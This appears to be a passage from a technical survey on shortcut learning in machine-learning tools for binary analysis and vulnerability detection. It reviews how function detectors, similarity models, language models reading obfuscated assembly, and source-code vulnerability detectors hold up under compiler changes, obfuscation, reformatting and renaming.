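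Neither attempt shows that such detectors need padding. Yu and colleagues trained XDA and DeepDi on a mixture that included the SPEC benchmark programs, whose functions mostly have no padding between them. On held-out SPEC files, XDA's F1 score was at least 98.3% at every optimisation level, and DeepDi's was at least 95.3%. These scores are probably too high, because they split the files at random and the collection contained several versions of each program. But XDA must have used something other than padding to find functions in those files.

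### Ordinary compiler options

Detectors also make mistakes on programs that nobody has edited. Bundt and colleagues tested XDA, DeepDi and IDA Pro on BinKit, a public collection of GNU programs, after adding newer compilers and a new set of programs. The expanded collection contains about 49,000 files. These are the average F1 scores per file, written as fractions, so that 0.969 means 96.9%:

| How the programs were built | IDA Pro | XDA | DeepDi |
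|---|---|---|---|
| Standard optimisation levels | 0.908 | 0.976 | 0.952 |
| Optimised for size | 0.851 | 0.935 | 0.923 |
| Without copying functions into their callers | 0.909 | 0.971 | 0.961 |
| Able to load at any address | 0.954 | 0.978 | 0.946 |
| Obfuscated | 0.909 | 0.946 | 0.950 |
| Hardened against hijacking | 0.880 | 0.923 | 0.919 |
| All programs | 0.907 | 0.969 | 0.951 |

XDA beat IDA in every row, which suggests it is useful even without ideal conditions. IDA's precision was almost perfect, but it missed about 16% of functions. XDA missed 4% and made more false reports. Some of XDA's lead may come from memorisation, because it had trained on another part of the same collection, and GNU programs often share library functions. The ranking also depends on the test, since IDA found 99.8% of the functions in 64-bit Chromium.

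Results on some individual programs were very poor, much worse than the averages. In the calendar program gcal, DeepDi made more than 3,000 false detections at repeated copies of one instruction, `sub rsp, 8`. Prologues often use an instruction like this to reserve space on the stack, but in gcal the compiler used it to align the stack before calling a printing function with more than six arguments. DeepDi's input leaves out the constants in an instruction, so it can't distinguish `sub rsp, 8` from the `sub rsp, 56` that might open a real function and has to rely on the neighbouring instructions. Bundt and colleagues suspect that its training data never included this use.

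XDA and DeepDi both had their lowest averages on programs hardened with control-flow integrity, which restricts where indirect jumps and calls can lead. One version places a marker instruction at each permitted destination. A function may begin with this marker, so the usual prologue starts a few bytes later.

### More compilers in the training data

Bundt and colleagues next trained a series of XDA models on different sets of compilers and tested each on the hardened programs.

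| Compilers in the training data | Files | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| One version of GCC | 772 | 0.855 |
| Four versions of Clang, no GCC | 3,088 | 0.575 |
| Five versions of GCC | 3,860 | 0.857 |
| The five GCC and four Clang versions | 6,948 | 0.865 |
| The same, plus two newer Clang versions | 6,988 | 0.852 |
| The same nine, plus two newer GCC versions | 6,988 | 0.913 |
| All thirteen versions | 7,028 | 0.923 |
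| All thirteen, plus programs optimised for size | 7,058 | 0.924 |

The model trained only on Clang had four times as many files as the one trained on a single version of GCC, but it did much worse. Increasing the number of GCC files fivefold barely helped, but 40 files from two newer versions of GCC raised the score by almost five points. GCC has offered this kind of hardening only since version 8, so the new files probably resembled the test programs more closely. Small differences in the table, such as the last 0.001, may be due to chance.

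This is how a detector that depends on compiler-specific patterns should behave: a few examples of the right new pattern help it far more than additional examples of patterns already in its training data. New training data can therefore reduce the problems caused by ordinary compiler changes, at least for a while. Bundt and colleagues doubt that it can do so indefinitely, because one version of Clang alone lists 1,013 command-line options.

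They also found that deliberately altering a program without changing its behaviour can sharply lower the scores of XDA and DeepDi, while IDA's stays almost the same. Adding altered files to XDA's training data raised its score on such files from 0.198 to 0.938, but lowered its score on the hardened programs from 0.924 to 0.810, even though the altered files made up only about 1% of the training set. New alterations brought the retrained model's score back below 0.5. XDA seems to have learned to handle the particular alterations in its training data while becoming somewhat worse on ordinary code.

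### Unfamiliar optimisation levels

Yu and colleagues trained XDA and DeepDi on Linux programs compiled with GCC, using one optimisation level at a time, and tested them on Windows programs compiled with Visual Studio. DeepDi still recognised at least 96.6% of the instructions, but it found only 21–77% of the function starts, and XDA found 0.03–3.9%. DeepDi's developers ran this comparison and trained both models, so XDA might do somewhat better with other settings, but the gap is very large. Recognising instructions carries over to new compilers much better than finding function starts, probably because the processor fixes the meaning of an instruction, while each compiler has its own way of beginning a function.

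In *RustBound*, Evans, Hawkins and Wang changed only the optimisation level, compiling 300 Rust programs at five levels with one version of the Rust compiler. The collection has about 8.7 million functions. Simple signatures don't work on it because every two-byte sequence that began a function in the training programs also occurred in places that were not function starts.

When the training and test programs had the same optimisation level, XDA's F1 score for function starts was about 0.999. These are its scores when the levels differed:

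| Trained on | Tested on O0 | O1 | O2 | O3 | Oz (smallest size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O0 | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.889 |
| O1 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.378 | 0.008 | 0.027 |
| O2 | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.906 |
| O3 | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.936 |
| Oz | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The model trained on O1 code did much worse on more heavily optimised programs. On O2, 97% of its reports were correct, but it found only 23% of the functions. A model would produce this pattern if it relied on a cue that is reliable when present but usually missing.

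But most of the table is evidence against a general failure on new optimisation levels. The model trained on O0 scored 0.986 on O3, although O0 differs more from O3 than O1 does. The score of 0.008 is suspiciously low. Rust normally links a precompiled standard library into every program, and much of that code is the same at every level, so the model should have found at least those functions. Evans and colleagues don't explain the result, and a fault in that training run could have caused it. The shared library code may also have raised the other scores.

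Training one XDA model on only 20 labelled programs from each of the five levels brought every score to at least 0.996. Without training on these programs, Ghidra scored at least 0.929 at every level, and IDA at least 0.977.

### A newer disassembler

*DISA* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) combines ideas from DeepDi and XDA. Like DeepDi, Disa decodes an instruction at every byte. It then passes 512 of these possible instructions at a time to a transformer, whereas DeepDi's final step uses only seven. Wang and colleagues removed repeated sequences from their data before splitting it into training and test sets, which reduces the opportunity for memorisation.

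Their experiments vary the compiler settings and the degree of obfuscation, rather than padding alone. Models trained only on O0 were very poor at finding functions in programs compiled at higher optimisation levels. The researchers also used a tool that searches for compiler options that make a program's bytes differ as much as possible from the O0 version. These options made function starts much harder to find but hardly affected the recognition of instructions, as in Yu and colleagues' test.

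For the obfuscation tests, Wang and colleagues trained Disa, XDA and the recurrent network on a broad mixture of Linux and Windows programs, and used DeepDi as published. One obfuscator inserts junk bytes to make disassemblers lose their place, much as random padding did to Nucleus. The other, Tigress, rewrites the source code to make it hard to follow. The F1 scores for programs compiled at O2 were:

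| Detector | Junk bytes | Tigress |
|---|---|---|
| Disa | 0.930 | 0.912 |
| DeepDi | 0.831 | 0.757 |
| XDA | 0.808 | 0.787 |
| Recurrent network | 0.705 | 0.712 |
| Ghidra | 0.552 | 0.600 |
| IDA Pro | 0.070 | 0.799 |

IDA performed well against random padding but found almost no functions when junk bytes were present, because it could not decode much of the code. Hand-written rules are therefore not always the safer choice. The learned detectors seem to have been partly protected because they weigh many bytes or instructions and don't need to decode the whole file correctly.

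Disa's advantage depended partly on whether its training data covered the platform being tested. When Wang and colleagues trained it only on 64-bit Linux programs, it still scored 0.921 on the Linux programs with junk bytes, but only 0.769 on the Windows programs altered with Tigress. That was slightly below XDA with the same training (0.780) and IDA (0.799). None of the detectors tested is a large language model, and Wang and colleagues leave a comparison with one to future work.

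## Rewritten binaries: similarity models and language models that read assembly

Once a tool has found where functions begin, an analyst often wants to know whether any of them match known code. A router's software may contain an old library function with a known flaw, and new malware may reuse code from an earlier version. Binary similarity models look for such matches. *How Machine Learning Is Solving the Binary Function Similarity Problem* (Marcelli, Graziano and colleagues, 2022) counts two functions as similar if they come from the same source code, even if the compiler, its settings or the processor differ.

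Most of these models turn each function into an embedding, a list of numbers used as coordinates. Training moves functions from the same source closer together and others further apart. To search a large database, an analyst computes the embedding of every stored function once, then looks for those nearest to the new function's embedding.

Some models read a function's instructions as text. Others use its control-flow graph, which divides the function into blocks of instructions that run from start to finish, with an arrow wherever execution can pass from one block to another. A compiler can change this graph without changing what the function does, so the graph is still a surface pattern, even though it seems closer to program semantics than the bytes are.

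### Simple baselines and published rankings

Two re-evaluations from 2020 and 2022 concern models older than today's large language models, but they are still useful because they show how well a similarity model can score while capturing little of what a function does.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Binary Code Similarity Analysis using Interpretable Feature Engineering and Lessons Learned*, compiled 51 software packages in up to 1,352 ways. The resulting collection, BinKit, has 243,128 files and about 36 million functions. They also wrote TikNib, a similarity tool with no neural network. It chooses from 47 simple counts and averages, such as the number of blocks, loops, arithmetic instructions and calls. For each one, it calculates the relative difference between functions A and B:

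δ = |A − B| / max(A, B)

The similarity score is 1 minus the average difference. If one version of a function has ten blocks and the other has eight, and both have four calls, the differences are 0.2 and 0, and the score is 0.9.

Kim and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random matching pair scores higher than a random non-matching pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. TikNib's AUC was 0.96 when the optimisation level varied and 0.98 when the compiler or processor did. Kim and colleagues considered this comparable to VulSeeker, a neural model, but did not argue that TikNib was the best method.

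Marcelli and colleagues objected that VulSeeker's figure came from different data and that each of these tests varied only one kind of setting. They used Catalog1, which reduces a function's raw bytes to a short fingerprint, to show how easy such tests are. Its AUC was 0.92 when only the optimisation level changed, but 0.73 when the compiler and its version changed too.

They then tested ten published approaches on common data. In the hardest test, the compiler, its settings and the processor could all differ, and each true match competed with 100 wrong ones. These are some of the results:

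| Model | Input | AUC | True match ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network from 2019 | Graph and instruction counts | 0.87 | 44% |
| The same network | Graph without instructions | 0.82 | 29% |
| Gemini (unrelated to Google's model) | Graph and hand-picked features | 0.81 | 28% |
| SAFE | Instructions as text | 0.83 | 9% |
| Asm2Vec | Instructions along random paths | 0.65 | 7% |

Many models whose developers had reported improvements over earlier work had similar AUCs. The ranking also depended on the measure. SAFE had a slightly higher AUC than Gemini but ranked the true match first only a third as often.

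The second row is the most relevant to shortcuts. That network received no information about the instructions, yet its AUC was only 0.05 lower than the full version's. A graph's shape is legitimate evidence, but a model that depends on it this heavily should fail when the shape changes. *Improving ML-based Binary Function Similarity Detection* (2024) adapts attribution methods to measure this dependence, and improves similarity models by reducing it.

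### Missed matches after rewriting

In *Fool Me If You Can*, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the graph or the order of the instructions changes. They applied eight kinds of semantics-preserving transformation to 620 compiled programs, producing 9,565 variants. Some transformations rearrange existing code, for instance by moving blocks to different places in the file. Others add instructions that cancel out or never run. Control-flow flattening sends every step of a function through one central switch, so the original loops and branches no longer appear in the graph.

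Of the six models tested, Genius and Gemini use the control-flow graph, Asm2Vec and SAFE use embeddings of instructions, and Trex and BinShot are transformers. The table gives the share of true matches that each model missed before and after two of the transformations. The first makes small changes within the existing code, such as swapping registers or substituting equivalent instructions.

| Model | Small changes in place | Blocks reordered |
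|---|---|---|
| Genius | 6% → 44% | 5% → 9% |
| Gemini | 11% → 45% | 10% → 14% |
| Asm2Vec | 18% → 27% | 30% → 31% |
| SAFE | 22% → 49% | 24% → 31% |
| Trex | 10% → 17% | 10% → 14% |
| BinShot | 5% → 73% | 3% → 96% |

Reordering the blocks doesn't change the control-flow graph. The share of matches missed rose by only 1 to 7 percentage points for five of the models, so the reordered functions were still recognisable. BinShot, which had been the most accurate, missed nearly all the matches. It doesn't use the graph and evidently relied on the order of the instructions in the file.

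Flattening had the opposite effect. Genius went from missing 5% of matches to missing 72%, and Gemini from 10% to 71%, while BinShot still performed fairly well. This contrast is better evidence of a shortcut than a low score alone, because it shows that each type of model fails when the cue it relies on changes.

Adding code gave a similar result on a smaller scale. Genius and Gemini withstood added instructions that cancel out, which only lengthen the first block. They did worse when the researchers added code that never runs, because the jump around it creates a new block in the graph. Added code may cause a different problem for Trex and BinShot, which accept only about 250 tokens, because it can push part of the original function out of the input. A model may then miss a match because it lost information, not necessarily because it used a shortcut.

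Trex did well on both transformations in the table, although it is the same type of transformer as BinShot. Trex was trained partly on short records of what functions do when an emulator runs them. Uhm and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference, which would fit Bundt and colleagues' conjecture that models trained without execution results learn only surface patterns. But the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

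The researchers tested the in-place changes on sample code but did not formally prove that they preserve behaviour, so a few of the missed matches could be correct.

### False matches and shifted attention

Uhm and colleagues also tried to make BinShot match unrelated functions. They used the model's scores to help choose instructions that never run, added these to thousands of functions, and compared each function with ten targets. With at most 20 added instructions, they succeeded in 80% of cases on average, ranging from 61% to 98% depending on the target. With up to 100, they succeeded in at least 98.9% of cases for every target.

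These rates come from a deliberate search for errors, so they don't show how often BinShot would confuse ordinary functions. The other models made far fewer errors on the same altered functions. Averaged over the ten targets, Trex wrongly matched 14% of the functions, Asm2Vec 10%, and the remaining three models 3–4%. Some of those errors might have occurred without the added code. The models closest to BinShot in design were not always the most affected. SAFE, for example, also reads instructions but made few errors.

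The researchers applied two attribution methods to 1,000 functions to see what had changed inside BinShot. The first, SHAP, estimates how much each instruction pushes the model towards or away from a match. In one example, three instructions that load addresses and one that calls another function counted against a match before the edit and in favour of it afterwards.

The second method measures how strongly the model's loss responds to a small change in each instruction's representation. This response weakened after the edit, which Uhm and colleagues interpret as the model attending less to important features. That may be right, but their search stopped as soon as BinShot accepted a match, so the altered functions all lie near the model's decision threshold. They suggest that this is why the SHAP values moved towards zero. They also warn that attribution methods can disagree, as Warnecke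 and colleagues found with VulDeePecker.

### Naming functions without library names

A stripped binary still contains the names of the functions it imports from shared libraries, such as `connect`, because the operating system uses these names to find the functions when the program starts. David, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Neural Reverse Engineering of Stripped Binaries using Augmented Control Flow Graphs*, used the imported names to predict the name the programmer had given each function in the stripped file.

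The system Nero works out the possible order of the calls and, where it can, the values that the program passes to them. One call becomes `connect(RET, ARG, 16)`, where `RET` is the result of an earlier call and `ARG` is an argument of the surrounding function. A neural network then predicts the function's name from these calls.

Some developers hide their programs' imported names to slow down analysts. David and colleagues imitated this by blanking the list of names in each file. They scored predictions by the words in the function name, so predicting `open` for `open_file` has full precision but 50% recall.

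| Model | F1 score with imported names | Without them | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nero, graph version | 45.5% | 38.8% | 15% |
| DIRE, adapted to this task | 35.5% | 24.4% | 31% |
| Debin, not a neural network | 33.7% | 30.1% | 11% |
| Recurrent network on plain assembly | 21.7% | 14.7% | 32% |
| Transformer on plain assembly | 19.6% | 14.7% | 25% |

Nero kept most of its score when the names of called functions were removed because the values passed to each call remained visible. For example, a final argument of 16 is still a clue that the call is to `connect`.

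These losses show how much useful information the imported names contain, but they are not evidence of a shortcut. David and colleagues removed the names from both the training set and the test set, so the models could adapt to their absence. An invariance test would train a model with the names and remove them only for the test, and the losses would probably be larger. Even then, a moderate loss would be reasonable, because a call to `connect` is good evidence that a function deals with networks, and human analysts use it too.

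### Harder code or a missing cue

Language models can now explain assembly (machine instructions written as text) in ordinary sentences. They can also work on the output of a decompiler, a tool that turns machine code into C-like code. Researchers test them on obfuscated programs, which behave the same as the originals but are deliberately hard to follow.

As with the disguised SWE-bench tasks, accuracy may drop because the model has lost a cue or because the altered code is harder for any reader. Testing the model on the original code measures the size of the drop but doesn't explain it. A stronger control gives people the same altered code. If they lose as much accuracy as the model, the drop may reflect only the added difficulty of the code.

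*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) includes this human control but uses source code instead of assembly. Accuracy generally fell as obfuscation got heavier, but seldom steadily. Several small models, including Llama-3.1-8B, did better on lightly obfuscated programs than on the originals. If these models had depended heavily on the cues that light obfuscation removes, their scores should have fallen.

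The models had particular trouble with flattened code, where a stored number determines which part of the program runs next. Adding helper functions that pass control from one to another caused them less trouble. People also have to keep track of the number at every step to follow flattened code, so the errors look more like a failure to follow difficult code than reliance on a missing cue.

Assembly is difficult for many language models even without obfuscation. In *C-ing Clearly*, Poncu, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on explanations written by another language model so that it could find vulnerabilities in assembly. Its F1 score was 4.9% when the other model had seen only the assembly and 9.9% when it had also seen the C source. Scores this low leave little room to measure any further loss from obfuscation.

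### Stronger models on obfuscated assembly

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASIF*, compared language models on plain and obfuscated versions of the same assembly. They took 30 pieces of code and altered each in four ways: with false branches, flattening, substituted instructions, and all three together. Five experts prepared questions and reference answers, and GPT-5.4 graded the models' answers. These are the average grades out of 100:

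| Model | Plain | False branches | Flattened | Substituted instructions | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 79.1 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.2 | 76.9 | 78.5 | 67.2 | 74.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.6 | 68.0 | 79.7 | 59.6 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.0 | 66.4 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 56.1 | 60.6 | 69.3 | 51.6 | 63.8 |

With all three transformations, the first four models lost between 3 and 9 points, and Qwen3-Coder-Plus gained almost 8. None of them collapsed as BinShot did when the blocks were reordered, or as the function detectors did when the padding changed. The tasks differ, though, and an explanation that is only partly right can still get a good grade.

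With only 30 pieces of code, small differences may be due to chance. Three of the five models scored higher on flattened code, though there is no obvious reason why flattening would make assembly easier to explain. Claude Opus 4.6's drop of 13 points on substituted instructions is larger, but it scored higher when the code combined substitution with two other transformations, so this drop is not clear evidence of a shortcut either.

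The models may also have answered partly from names that no transformation had changed. Wang and colleagues kept identifiers such as the names of called functions in their training data, and the test code may have kept them too. The comparison includes the plain version as a control but no human results.

Wang and colleagues also tested commercial protection tools that translate a program into instructions for an invented processor and attach an interpreter to run them. Models had to work out what each invented instruction did. The best scores were 75% for Code Virtualizer and 41% for Themida, both by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 77% for VMProtect, by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each score came from a different leaderboard setting. No model could have known these instructions from ordinary assembly, so the scores are some evidence that models can work out unfamiliar code. They can't show that models rely on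 a surface cue, because the test has no unprotected version for comparison.

### Whether reasoning helps

*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tests whether language models can restore obfuscated decompiler output to its original form. The researchers combined up to six transformations and compared ordinary language models with two that reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1.

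Decompiled code usually can't be run, so the researchers estimated how much of the code's meaning each model preserved. Their score combines the similarity of two embeddings with the overlap in features such as function calls and return values. With all six transformations applied, DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.9%, compared with 58.3% for ChatDEOB, a model trained for this task, and 54.6% for ReCopilot, a model trained on other kinds of binary analysis. The researchers conclude that reasoning matters more than specialist knowledge when obfuscation is severe. But DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and the other two have 7 billion each, so its size may explain the difference.

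DeepSeek-V3 is a fairer comparison because it shares a base model with DeepSeek-R1. The table gives both models' scores for single transformations, along with the score of the obfuscated code before any model changed it.

| Transformation | Code left as it was | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False branches | 71.0% | 71.3% | 69.4% |
| Substituted instructions | 86.2% | 79.8% | 81.6% |
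| Flattening | 68.2% | 62.3% | 72.2% |
| Arithmetic mixed with logic | 73.7% | 74.2% | 74.7% |
| Conditions with a fixed outcome | 70.0% | 67.4% | 63.1% |
| Assignments split into steps | 60.8% | 59.8% | 57.4% |
| Average | 71.6% | 69.1% | 69.7% |

Reasoning seems to have helped most with flattening, where DeepSeek-R1 scored ten points higher than DeepSeek-V3. This makes sense because undoing flattening requires following the program's steps in order. On average, though, the two models scored almost the same, both slightly below the code they started from. The o1 model scored below the untouched code on all six transformations.

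The measure may partly explain the poor result, because a correct rewrite can lose points for looking different from the original. DeepSeek-R1 did make the code much simpler by a standard estimate of reading effort. But the researchers noticed that some models, including GPT-4o, simplified so aggressively that they lost part of the meaning, and simpler code helps an analyst only if it still describes what the program does.

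This benchmark has no human control, so it can't show whether models fail because the code is difficult or because cues are missing. Individual errors sometimes give a better idea of what went wrong. In *Deconstructing Obfuscation* (2025), which tested language models on obfuscated assembly, GPT-4.5 mistook an intermediate value for the program's final output. It seems to have lost track of the calculation, as people also do. An agent with a debugger could have run the program and checked the value.

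## Altered source code: what vulnerability detectors respond to

The tests on machine code were mostly invariance tests. A security flaw in source code also allows a sensitivity test, because the patched version looks almost the same but should get the opposite answer. This C function, adapted from an example by Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, has such a flaw:

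```c
void copy_numbers(void) {
    int source[10] = {0};
    int *data = (int *)alloca(10);
    memcpy(data, source, 10 * sizeof(int));
    printIntLine(data[0]);
}
```

The call to `alloca` reserves 10 bytes of memory. An `int` usually takes up four bytes, so `memcpy` then writes 40 bytes into a space meant for 10. The patch changes one line:

```c
    int *data = (int *)alloca(10 * sizeof(int));
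```

To recognise the flaw, a detector has to compare the buffer's size on one line with the amount copied on another. It could instead rely on several surface patterns. Many functions with memory errors call `memcpy`, but a rule that flags every function calling `memcpy` will flag both versions. Counting the uses of `sizeof` separates them, but would wrongly flag a patch that used `alloca(40)`. Even the name `data` could be a cue if it happened to be more common in the projects that supplied the flawed functions.

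### Labels that depend on other code

The flaw in `copy_numbers` is visible within the function, but flaws in real projects often aren't. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme surveyed 81 papers on learned vulnerability detection published at leading venues from 2020 to 2024. In 88% of them, the model had to decide whether a function was vulnerable from that function alone.

To find out how often this is possible, the researchers took 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three popular datasets, BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours examining the functions and their patches. Only 151 of the 300 functions were vulnerable. Many of the wrong labels arose because the datasets count every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable. For example, if a fix adds a parameter to one function, the programmer also has to change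 all the functions that call it, and these harmless functions are then labelled vulnerable too.

None of the 151 vulnerable functions could be identified as vulnerable without knowing about code outside the function. For example, one function from the machine-learning library TensorFlow divides by an argument called `num_splits`. It crashes if that argument is zero, but nothing in the function shows whether any caller ever passes zero. For 82 of 90 functions labelled safe, the researchers could invent surrounding code that would make the function vulnerable.

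This is a strict standard, since a human reviewer might reasonably object to an unchecked division without looking up the callers. Under it, though, a detector given only the function usually has to guess at the rest of the program.

Published detectors nevertheless score well. To test how well a classifier could score using surface patterns alone, the researchers trained a simple one, built from many small decision trees, on only the word counts of each function. The last column of this table follows from the share of functions labelled vulnerable in each dataset.

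| Dataset | Labels correct, of 100 "vulnerable" functions | F1, best published detector | F1, word counts only | F1, flagging every function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 39 | 96% | 86% | 9% |
| Devign | 47 | 68% | 62% | 65% |
| DiverseVul | 65 | 48% | 11% | 10% |

The BigVul result is striking because the classifier had no information about word order. On Devign, its F1 score was lower than that of a detector that flags everything, so accuracy is the fairer measure. The classifier's accuracy was 63%, compared with 68% for the best detector and 52% for always answering "safe". On DiverseVul, word counts were almost useless. The experiment shows that a detector could score very well on BigVul using surface patterns, but it doesn't prove that the published detectors do so.

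### Training on one edit and testing on another

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested six transformer detectors, all small by current standards, by applying 11 semantics-preserving edits to their test data. The edits included renaming parameters, reordering them, inserting code that never runs, and copying code from the training set into a comment. The eleventh edit applied one of the other ten at random.

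Extra whitespace and new names lowered the models' accuracy by about one percentage point or less. Defining an extra function and calling it reduced accuracy by 1.8 to 18.1 points, depending on the model, and the copied comments reduced it by 2.1 to 11.5 points.

Earlier studies had found that adding edited programs to the training data restores most of the lost accuracy. Risse and Böhme suspected that the models were only learning to cope with the particular edit. They therefore trained each model on data altered by one edit and tested it on data altered by another, for every combination. These are the average changes from the original scores:

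| Edits applied to | Devign (accuracy) | VulDeePecker data (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Test data only | −2.5 points | −4.3 points |
| Training and test data, same edit | −0.7 points | −0.8 points |
| Training and test data, different edits | −3.2 points | −5.9 points |

Training on the edit used in testing recovered most of the lost performance, while training on a different edit reduced performance further. XDA had behaved similarly when Bundt and colleagues retrained it on altered machine code. Training on a random mixture of the other edits recovered part of the lost performance.

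The models' accuracy losses on Devign were small, but so was their advantage over always answering "safe". They averaged 65.7%, and that baseline would have scored about 54%, so a loss of 2.5 points is about a fifth of the advantage.

### Patched functions

Risse and Böhme also collected the patched version of every vulnerable function in Devign. The resulting dataset, VulnPatchPairs, has about 26,200 functions, half vulnerable and half patched. Models trained on the ordinary Devign data averaged 43.4% accuracy on VulnPatchPairs, which is worse than guessing.

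A model that overlooked the patches and gave both versions of every function the same answer would score exactly 50%. CodeBERT, the worst of the six, scored 29.4%, so the share of pairs in which it got both versions wrong must exceed the share in which it got both right by 41 percentage points. Something in the patched functions therefore made it more likely to call them vulnerable.

Patches often add code, and the model may have associated longer functions with flaws. Alternatively, the two halves of the dataset may differ in layout, because the vulnerable functions came from Devign while Risse and Böhme extracted the patched ones from the projects themselves. Wrong labels also limit how well any model could perform. The researchers checked 100 of the functions labelled vulnerable and could confirm a flaw in only 68.

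Training on pairs of flawed code and its patched version raised average accuracy to 59.8% on new pairs. These models scored only 55.9% on the ordinary test data, so the training helped only slightly with finding flaws in general.

### Keeping or removing the flaw

Das and colleagues ran invariance and sensitivity tests on the same detectors. They trained five detectors on SARD, a public code collection in which comments mark each flaw and its fix. DeepWukong, ReVeal and DeepDFA work on graphs of the program, while LineVul and SySeVR work on tokens.

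The researchers wrote a tool that recognises ten types of flaw and edits the code in two ways. For a flaw like the one in `copy_numbers`, one kind of edit makes the buffer slightly smaller or the copy slightly larger, so the flaw remains. The other kind makes the two sizes equal, which removes it. Averaging the published figures over the types of flaw gives the share of verdicts that changed:

| Detector | Flaw kept | Flaw removed |
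|---|---|---|
| DeepWukong | 1% | 28% |
| ReVeal | 1% | 10% |
| DeepDFA | 2% | 11% |
| LineVul | 0% | 0% |
| SySeVR | 6% | 30% |
| Average | 2% | 16% |
| Ideal detector | 0% | 100% |

A detector that ignored buffer sizes altogether would also pass this invariance test, so the 2% in the first column is not enough to show robustness. After the flaw was removed, 84% of the "vulnerable" verdicts remained, so the detectors were mostly insensitive to the part of the code that made it vulnerable. No edit that removed a flaw changed LineVul's verdict.

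The other four detectors responded somewhat more often when the flaw disappeared. Some of that difference comes from a type of flaw defined by a call to a risky input function such as `fgets`. DeepWukong and SySeVR changed their verdict every time an edit removed the call, but a rule that only searched for the function's name would do the same.

Das and colleagues also made edits unrelated to the flaw. Inserting `if(0==1) return;`, a condition that is never true, lowered DeepWukong's recall by 29% and ReVeal's by 21%. The training data is the likely cause. SARD's fixes add a condition of this kind, such as `if(5!=5)`, in 326 files, so the two detectors may have learned to treat it as a sign that the code is safe. DeepDFA, which analyses only how data moves through the program, was almost unaffected. Renaming variables lowered LineVul's precision by 68%, although that detector had not responded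 to any correction to a buffer size.

### Formatting

SARD consists largely of short test programs, so its odd conditions are weak evidence about ordinary software. In *Broken Promises* (2023), Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues looked for similar cues in BigVul, which comes from real projects. In one case, LineVul correctly flagged a function from the source code of the programming language PHP whose flaw was an unchecked type conversion. The tokens that most influenced its prediction were `float`, `{{` and `}}`, from a line that fills a table with zeros.

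These tokens occurred together in 198 vulnerable functions and 67 safe ones in the training data. BigVul has about 13 safe functions for every vulnerable one, so the combination was roughly 40 times as common in vulnerable code. When the researchers wrote the zeros differently and changed some line breaks, LineVul classified the function as safe.

They then altered the whole test set. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of vulnerable functions found and the share of safe functions correctly labelled safe. Random guessing would score 50% on this measure.

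| Test code | CodeT5+ | LineVul | ReVeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 93% | 64% |
| Reformatted in one of four standard styles | 59% | 58–59% | 63–64% |
| Reformatted, random names, no comments | 51% | 50% | 62% |
| Obfuscated | 54% | 52% | 51% |

Unlike obfuscation or misleading names, reformatting changes only spaces and line breaks, so it can't make the code harder to understand in the same way. The drop of about 35 points is therefore some of the clearest evidence of a shortcut in this field. BigVul's vulnerable and safe functions evidently differ in layout, and both transformers depended on that difference. ReVeal uses a program graph that omits layout, so reformatting barely affected it, but it was also much less accurate to begin with.

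To estimate the overall loss, Imgrund and colleagues averaged the scores on the altered versions, giving more weight to versions that a language model rated as more natural. They called the relative change in score the confounding effect:

c = (weighted average score − original score) / original score

The paper's summary reports losses of up to 30%, but the figures in its results table give 37% for LineVul and 38% for CodeT5+. The exact size of the loss depends on which edits the researchers chose, so it matters less than the cause. Converting the training code to a uniform style raised the transformers' scores on reformatted code to 66–69%, still far below their original results.

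### Names from particular projects

Layout and names differ between projects. In *Unveiling Project-Specific Bias in Neural Code Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) trained CodeBERT on functions from 700 projects. The model was 81.7% accurate on other functions from the same projects, but 64.0% accurate on functions from 200 unseen projects.

They used integrated gradients to find the most influential tokens. Names of functions, variables and macros (abbreviations that programmers define) made up 52% of the vocabulary but 87% of the most influential 1%. To describe the cues that might attract a model, they proposed a measure called Cond-Idf. For a word w and a label l, such as "vulnerable", it is:

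Cond-Idf(w, l) = p(l | w) × log( N / n(w) )

Here p(l | w) is the share of the word's occurrences that have the label, N is the number of projects, and n(w) is the number of projects that contain the word. Suppose a name occurs in only one of 700 projects and always in vulnerable functions. With natural logarithms, its score is 1 × ln 700, or 6.6. If the memory-allocation function `malloc` occurs in 600 of the projects, and 55% of its occurrences are in vulnerable functions, its score is 0.08.

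Words with high Cond-Idf scores also tended to have high attribution scores. But a word's Cond-Idf score depends mostly on how rare the word is. A name found in one project and split evenly between vulnerable and safe functions would still score 3.3, even though it would not help predict the label. The match with attribution is therefore weaker evidence than the drop in accuracy on new projects.

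Li and colleagues tried to make the model less dependent on names. They grouped training functions with similar control flow and added a loss term that pushed the model to give similar functions with the same label similar representations. They also trained the model on deliberately renamed code. Accuracy on renamed functions from unseen projects rose from 61.5% to 64.8%, but accuracy on the unedited functions rose only from 64.0% to 64.7%.

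The model became resistant to renaming but recovered less than one of the almost 18 points it had lost on new projects. Names may have been a smaller part of the problem than the attribution scores suggested, or the model may have started relying on other patterns specific to the training projects. Near copies of the same code within a project could also have inflated the original 81.7%, as Allamanis found in other datasets.

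### PrimeVul and scoring by pairs

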